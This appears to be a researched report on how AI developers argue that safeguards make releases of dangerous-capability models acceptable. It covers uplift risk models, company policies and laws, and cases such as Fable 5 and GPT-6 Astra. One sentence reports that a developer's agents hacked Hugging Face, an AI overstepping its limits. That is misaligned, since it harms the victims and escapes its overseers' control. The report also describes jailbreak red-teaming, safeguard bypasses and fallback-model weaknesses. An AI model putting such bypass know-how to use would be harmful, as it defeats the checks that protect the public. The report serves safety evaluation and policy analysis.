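The figure of 0.6 is the sum of the expected successes from the three groups: 0.06 from 60 people with a 0.1% chance each, 0.24 from 30 people with a 0.8% chance each, and 0.3 from 10 people with a 3% chance each. Multiplying it by *D* would convert expected successes into expected damage.

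Without safeguards, the model would add 1.27 successes a year (1.4 − 0.13). With them, it adds 0.47 (0.6 − 0.13). The safeguards remove about 63% of the uplift, and the remaining 0.47 is the residual risk.

Doubling the time removes 80% of the uplift among attackers who invest a month, but only half among those who invest a year. Those willing to invest a year are a tenth of the attackers but account for half of the remaining successes. To reduce the risk further, a developer would have to slow them in particular, perhaps with account reviews that look for patterns over several months.

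Whether 0.47 added successes a year is acceptable depends on how much risk society tolerates, which the model doesn't specify. The product would pass with a limit of 0.5 but fail with a limit of 0.1, even though it removes most of the uplift.

### Measuring how long evasion takes

The AI Security Institute's guidance on evaluating safeguards has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then describes the safeguards it plans to use. It collects evidence that they work, makes a plan for reassessing them regularly, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The guidance recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or check it, and that developers publish their justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

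These steps do not determine how much evidence is enough. A developer can learn that testers needed 40 hours to get an answer and still not know whether 40 hours makes the product safe. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers the uplift model as one way to set thresholds for such measurements. The institute's staff helped write the model, so this is not an independent endorsement.

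In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them. Testers then try to get the requests answered, using any wording and in any order. The developer plots how many answers each tester has obtained against the hours spent.

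The testers should be at least as capable as the novices they stand in for. The hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them for success, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company. It also runs a public competition that pays only for requests that get answered. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while real attackers need answers in a useful order, so the test should overstate what a novice could get.

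Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally use.

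If the developer retrained the safeguards only once a day, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it to get answers to every request in the set in an afternoon, before the next update. A real novice could use only a few answers that day. In the test, the safeguards are therefore updated every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first.

Jailbroken answers can also be worse than the model's normal ones, and grading should account for this drop in quality. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack cut a model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, while another cut it only to 49%. An attacker who gets an answer may therefore get a worse one than the model would have given without safeguards.

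Attackers can also buy help, which is a reason to measure evasion in money as well as time. The research organisation FAR.AI now does this for four leading models, as it announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

### From an estimate to a safety case

The uplift model gives a number for one route to harm at one time. To show that a release is safe, the developer must also argue that it has covered the important routes and that the number will stay low. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues outline therefore has three main claims:

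- The route to harm that the developer studied is the only one through which the product could push this class of risk above the threshold.
- Risk through that route will stay below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain and the developer follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place and effective.

Most of the evidence supports the middle claim. The developer has to show that its requests are representative, that its testers are better than real novices, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the product, and that the model does not behave differently during testing. If the estimated risk is above the threshold, the developer doesn't release the product. Testing continues after release, and testers can search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as attackers would.

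If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to correct the problem by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month period is arbitrary and stands in for however long a developer would need.

To check whether a month is quick enough, they simulated a product whose safeguards suddenly stop working when someone releases a universal jailbreak. The simulated attackers start at different times, and some are partway through their attempts when the jailbreak appears. Those attackers keep their progress and continue at the faster pace of someone using the unsafeguarded version. The risk therefore rises gradually, and with the example inputs it took three months to cross the threshold.

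The three-month lag depends on those inputs, and it would be much shorter for an attack that takes only days to carry out. The three months also begin when the jailbreak appears, whereas the developer's month begins when it detects the growing risk in its tests. If attackers kept the jailbreak secret for ten weeks, a developer who then took the full month would act too late. By then, the uplift in the invented example above would be climbing from 0.47 successes a year towards 1.27.

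### How far to trust the numbers

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer could choose values that err on the side of overstating the risk. No experiment can measure what share of would-be attackers would invest a month or a year, and small changes in that guess can affect the result. If 20% of people in the invented example would invest a year, instead of 10%, and 50% would invest a month, the remaining uplift rises from 0.47 to 0.66 successes a year.

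Expert surveys can supply a loose estimate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about epidemics caused by people. The median specialist put the yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. The fivefold increase is a judgement about conditions nobody had yet observed.

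Specialists may not be the best people to ask, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast the results of a randomised trial better than biosecurity and virology experts did. The trial tested whether access to language models helps people with laboratory work. The forecasters also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The uplift model would have to account for this difference between laboratory uplift and outbreak risk.

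The model could understate the risk because it assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed. An AI might persuade people to try who would otherwise have thought the task hopeless. If releasing the safeguarded product raised the number of attempts in the invented example from 100 to 150, there would be 0.9 successes a year, and the uplift would be 0.77 instead of 0.47. Research on computer security gives this concern some support. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks in which AI can change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each attack. All four contributed to the increase in risk, and no single factor was the most important throughout. These estimates are also tentative, but they show that a model can miss part of the increase if it lets AI affect only the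 chance of success.

The paper's method relies on attackers needing many answers over days or weeks, so it is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests. It is also hard to apply where there are many routes to harm, because no set of test requests will represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing especially easy tasks in such cases, reasoning that if people can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest. Assuming the worst everywhere to allow for all this uncertainty would produce so many false alarms that the method would be little use for decisions.

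Even so, the risk model is more informative than a refusal rate alone. Developers have to write down their assumptions about attackers, and outsiders can change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds. A result would be reassuring if it were well below the threshold, rather than just below it, under every plausible set of inputs.

### What safety engineers would change

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and some engineers think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a group of AI safety cases, including the one by Clymer and colleagues, mainly for beginning too late. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers regard an aircraft as safe because of decisions they made throughout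 its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

Clymer and colleagues start with a finished model that already has dangerous abilities. They cover what happens after release in some detail, so the complaint applies mostly to the period before release. A longer safety case would have to explain why the developer gave the model those abilities and what it did to avoid them. Steps to avoid them could also change the risk estimate. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lowers p_pre, whereas classifiers and bans increase E(r). If filtering halved the unsafeguarded uplift in the invented example, a universal jailbreak could restore at most 0.64 successes a year instead of 1.27.

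Feakins and colleagues want developers to follow the usual order of risk management, which is to identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Their example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model acquires dangerous knowledge from its training data, and the developer cannot remove every relevant text because there is too much data. The developer trains the model on human feedback, but this works imperfectly, so the developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone must then take responsibility for accepting whatever risk remains.

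They also differ on when the risk is low enough. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is complete once the risk is below the threshold, although they expect developers to keep reducing it where they can. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the responsible party must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is 0.5 successes a year and the product's uplift is 0.47. The developer could release it under the threshold rule, but the British rule would first require them to consider whether a better classifier or a slower release would prevent more harm at a reasonable cost.

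Another criticism is that some safety cases don't explain why their evidence supports their claims. Feakins and colleagues found this problem in an AI safety case about cyberattacks, which based a claim directly on test results. A similar objection applies to Clymer and colleagues, who support several claims only with the entry "Expert assessment". A fuller case would explain what the experts considered and why their judgement should count. Otherwise a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision already made.

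The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a safety case may leave out important threats, and mentions having outside experts write a "risk case" arguing the opposing side for regulators to read alongside it. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected this method. They propose looking for missing threats earlier, through a systematic hazard search and a log of what the developer did about each hazard.

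Their proposals would make it harder for a developer to overlook a danger, but the developer would still have to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from safety engineering may not work well for advanced AI, and that the field lacks the established standards on which other industries base their requirements. A developer who calculates an uplift of 0.47 successes a year therefore has no agreed industry figure to compare it with, unlike an aircraft engineer who calculates a failure rate.

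## Which company policies and laws let safeguards count?

Under most developers' safety policies, companies assess the model and the product at different stages. They first test the model's abilities to determine its category, then use the state of the safeguards to determine whether they may release it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements.

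The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vary in how they let safeguards count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still seems to be in force in early December 2026, although OpenAI announced plans in August to revise it.

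### What triggers the safeguards

All three companies start from what the model can do. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion this way, because the harm doesn't meet its definition of severe. It deals with political manipulation through rules on use and investigations of misuse.

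Anthropic has two thresholds for weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the expertise of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic's other thresholds concern misaligned AI and automated research. None of the company's thresholds covers cyberattacks, so a model's hacking ability could make it Critical under OpenAI's rules without putting it over any of Anthropic's thresholds.

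Google DeepMind's *critical capability levels* are the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigations. In April 2026, the company updated its account of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, an "AI Safety Level" could describe either a model or a set of safeguards. Since October 2024 the term has referred only to safeguards, which lets Anthropic match them to a model's particular abilities instead of assigning the whole model to one level.

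OpenAI's Critical threshold also applies before release. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Safeguards on the product alone would not satisfy that rule, because the danger also exists inside the company before release.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It had set out stricter controls in separate announcements but apparently had not published a new version of the framework.

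### What the safeguards must achieve

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To show that they do, the company can make three kinds of claim about malicious users:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Some users get help, but monitoring stops them before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm.
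- The people with access will not use it to cause severe harm.

OpenAI first identifies how the harm could occur in the planned deployment. For each route, it then chooses safeguards, a way to measure each one, and how effective each must be. It records the evidence and the residual risk in an internal report. Under these rules, a product can pass even if some jailbreaks succeed, as long as monitoring is fast enough, although fast monitoring is a weak defence against harms that need only a few answers.

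The standard in Anthropic's policy is close to the extraction argument, but it also covers stolen weights, which that argument does not address. For the lower weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. For the higher threshold, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic thinks this would probably also require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

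But these are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and exemptions for trusted users. For the more advanced weapons threat, it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. It expects to meet the recommended standard for the lower threshold continuously, but does not guarantee it.

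This promise is weaker than the company's original one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic first committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. It changed its approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

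Google DeepMind requires a designated internal body to review and approve a documented safety case before a product is broadly deployed, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google DeepMind also says it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

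In each case, the company that would profit from a release also judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

Outsiders also have a limited role at the other two companies. OpenAI will work with outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants it and good testing is available. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months but must get a full outside review only in certain cases, such as when the report covers models able to automate AI research and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Otherwise, Anthropic could conclude that its safeguards against biological misuse are adequate without any outside review. About once a year, it also commissions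 a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its decisions were right.

### When a rival's release counts

OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a rival's release cannot change a model's category. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how well those companies protect their models.

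A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk, since even perfect safeguards on a new product would not stop people who can already do harm with a rival's unprotected model. But it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen. OpenAI could meet one of the conditions by being slightly more protective than a very weak rival, which would provide little protection.

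Anthropic also allows the comparison, but with more procedural requirements. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with competitors' in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

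Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. Those measures protect models from theft, so this dependence on rivals is not by itself a reason to weaken a product's safeguards.

### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which is roughly the distinction between model and product.

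The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that create *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Putting a filter around the model doesn't change that number. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and mitigate the risks from its development, sale or use. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

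The Act's rules for systems depend mainly on what the system is for. A program that ranks job applicants, for instance, can count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. A general chatbot may not count as high-risk, even though someone could misuse it to get help with a pathogen. The Act therefore addresses such misuse mostly through its rules for models, even though many of the relevant safeguards are part of the product.

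The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. Developers who sign the safety chapter define risk tiers, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Their mitigations can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks.

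The Code therefore gives credit for measures in both the model and the product. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk and describes foreseeable conditions that would undermine that justification, which could include the discovery of a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code's structure, with risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

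### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they:

- set capability thresholds and test whether a model has reached them;
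- apply mitigations based on the results, and review whether these are adequate before deployment;
- use outside evaluators;
- protect unreleased model weights, respond to serious incidents, and manage risks from using models inside the company.

When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement.

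California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's for severe harm. But the definition excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose model behind a chatbot), so a developer could cite a textbook to claim the exclusion but couldn't cite a rival's chatbot.

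California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and can penalise them if they don't, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety that the frameworks must meet. Anthropic handles these duties in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't include everything the company has promised under the law.

### China's draft export list

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, while foreign customers could still use the same model through the company's website.

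The draft separates the model from the service, but it doesn't make the exemption depend on safeguards. A chatbot with poor safeguards can be exempt, and a model installed abroad may need a licence even if it has excellent classifiers. The draft also exempts technology that is already public as open source. China's commerce ministry names preventing misuse as one aim, but the distinction between model and service mainly controls who holds the technology, not how much harmful help users can get from it.

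### What the US government could block

In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its federal guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advises developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, and make sure they have managed it before deployment, with attention to marginal risk. The guidance is voluntary, and developers decide how much risk to accept.

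In October 2026, Politico published the confidential text of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

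A developer in such a case would presumably argue that its safeguards make catastrophe unlikely. The government would then need evidence about the product as well as the model, and might have to present that evidence before anyone had misused either. The proposal would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording.

### How low must the residual risk be?

None of the three companies gives a figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", Anthropic's "significantly more likely" and Google DeepMind's risk acceptability all leave room for judgement. Two reviewers could agree that a product would add 0.47 successful attacks a year and still disagree about whether it meets any of these standards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the 2025 version with clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations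 fit together. But the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so AI Lab Watch concludes that it is not much of a commitment.

The companies have reasons for avoiding fixed rules. Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid because nobody yet knows which tests and protections future models will need. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

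The policies also don't specify how certain a developer must be, how long a safeguard must hold, or how much evidence about a rival's product would justify weaker protection.

Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The EU's AI Office can question a developer's reasoning, but under the Code the developer still writes the first definition of acceptable risk.

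## How have companies used this argument to release models above a danger threshold?

Between May and August 2025, four companies stopped arguing that their most powerful models could not help with biological weapons and began relying on safeguards instead. Anthropic went first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not announce until August that the model had dangerous abilities and needed safeguards.

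AI Lab Watch reviewed these announcements in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) and found weaknesses in the companies' evidence that extremists could not misuse the products or steal the weights.

On misuse of the product, Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind's report had almost nothing about its safeguards, not even that classifiers blocked harmful answers. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. It also said that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests without them, yet the model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. (AI Lab Watch allowed that xAI might have meant to block only a narrower set of questions.)

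The companies' claims about preventing theft were weaker. Anthropic said it was protected against organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. It added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Outsiders can often hack an insider, so the exclusion leaves out some of them as well as dishonest employees. OpenAI gave no substantive account of its security, and AI Lab Watch found xAI's claim very implausible.

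AI Lab Watch considered misuse through the product a fairly small problem that companies largely knew how to solve. It worried that companies that justified themselves poorly on this problem would do no better on harder ones, such as misalignment or theft by governments. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published far more about their safeguards, and their models were also far more capable.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

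In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of organisations that defend computer systems and run critical software. The company said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

The model had not become less capable in the meantime. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. According to Axios, Anthropic had found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write code exploiting a known flaw in the core of Windows. Because only the safeguards had changed, the public release depended almost entirely on the extraction argument.

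Fable 5's classifiers look for requests on three subjects. When they detect one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving through its network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** At launch, most requests on these subjects went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than AI systems built for work on proteins. Gene therapy researchers need this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.
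- **Distillation.** This means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model, which its makers might then release without safeguards.

Because Fable 5 reroutes these requests to Opus 4.8, its marginal risk is easier to assess. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so an attacker whose request is flagged gets only help that was available before. The added risk comes from harmful requests that the classifiers miss.

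At launch, Anthropic removed Mythos 5's cyber safeguards for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards.

The 30-day retention rule applied to both products, even when customers reached them through another company's platform. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at the stored data and not to train models on it. The company said the rule caused real problems with customers, but that it needed the data to investigate jailbreaks.

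### What the tests before launch showed

Anthropic cites several tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards:

- In a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks, testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.
- Outside testing organisations also found none that worked on long tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period.
- One outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.
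- In Anthropic's own tests of hacking ability, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked requests outright. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests.

These results are good evidence that Fable 5 would frustrate an impatient novice, who is likely to try single requests and jailbreaks found online. They are less reassuring about skilled attackers, because the AI Security Institute needed little time to make progress. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop attackers before they use one at scale. This depends on monitoring as well as classifiers, and the launch announcement gave no figure for how quickly monitoring catches attackers.

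### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either product. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards.

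Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This evidence suggests that the bypass worked but gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get.

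Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only the edge of what the classifiers block. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may therefore reach only routine defensive work, while requests to build a chain of exploits stay blocked. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

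This reasoning fits the Amazon case, but it depends on the classifiers becoming harder to bypass as requests become more dangerous. One bypass on a borderline request can't confirm that. The tests that found no universal jailbreak are better evidence.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. By Anthropic's count, the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

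Anthropic and the government had no shared rule for deciding when a jailbreak makes a product unsafe. Anthropic objected that recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every company's safeguards are vulnerable to them. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, according to Anthropic's tests.

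### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This changed what users could get from a model already on sale.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. The public version could now search source code for flaws, but requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it, or analyse compiled programs still went to Opus 4.8.

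Anthropic ran its attack tests for this release with the product's normal safeguards on, and the tests revealed a weakness in rerouting requests to fallback models. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) highlights the results. In one set of tests, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from those requests, with none in the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic also found the product slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

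So a safeguard can make some answers less safe than the bare model's. When users misuse the system, the harm is limited because the fallback models are weaker and already public. The harm is more serious when someone attacks the user, such as by hiding instructions in a web page to take over an AI agent, because a less robust model is easier to attack.

Attackers can also combine models. According to paddo, the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 6,500 requests over 74 hours but failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It got four by adding a second, weaker model. A developer that tests its product only on its own would miss this kind of attack.

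Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. In most applications, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

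Anthropic has loosened the retention rule. Thirty days is now the default, and eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until Anthropic finishes a system that will run automated safety monitoring on data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes a similar exception for some vetted security customers who already had such terms. Classifiers can still check those customers' requests as they arrive, but for now Anthropic will find it harder to detect attacks spread over many requests.

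### What outsiders can check about Fable

The public can send requests to Fable and see which ones it reroutes. Security researchers can look for jailbreaks and submit them to Anthropic. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has also published some of the two products' scores side by side. But for hacking ability, its product pages list only Mythos 5.2's results, such as 76.3% on a test of long, multi-step attacks. These results show what the model can do with safeguards lifted, but not how much of that an attacker could get from Fable.

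Outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic on the rest. They can't inspect the logs to see how many attackers the monitoring caught, or check how carefully the company vets applicants for access to Mythos. They know the US testing centre's opinion of the safeguards only through Anthropic's summary.

Anthropic also judges which threshold the model has reached. For Mythos 5.2, it asked teams to work on difficult biology problems with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but criticised the method because Anthropic hadn't said what result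 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

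The most direct evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from experts who supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system in under 12 hours.

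Outside evidence was more mixed. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI still rated Astra Critical.

OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Part of the delay came after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The company paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger training runs for future versions until late August. On 1 September, it announced the Critical rating and its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra to the public two days later.

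A harmful request to the public version meets several safeguards:

1. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse. For accounts that seem risky, it can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses.
2. In higher-risk uses, classifiers watch the model's internal computations as it writes. If they detect a warning pattern, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether it is harmful.
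3. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model reasons about whether to block the answer.
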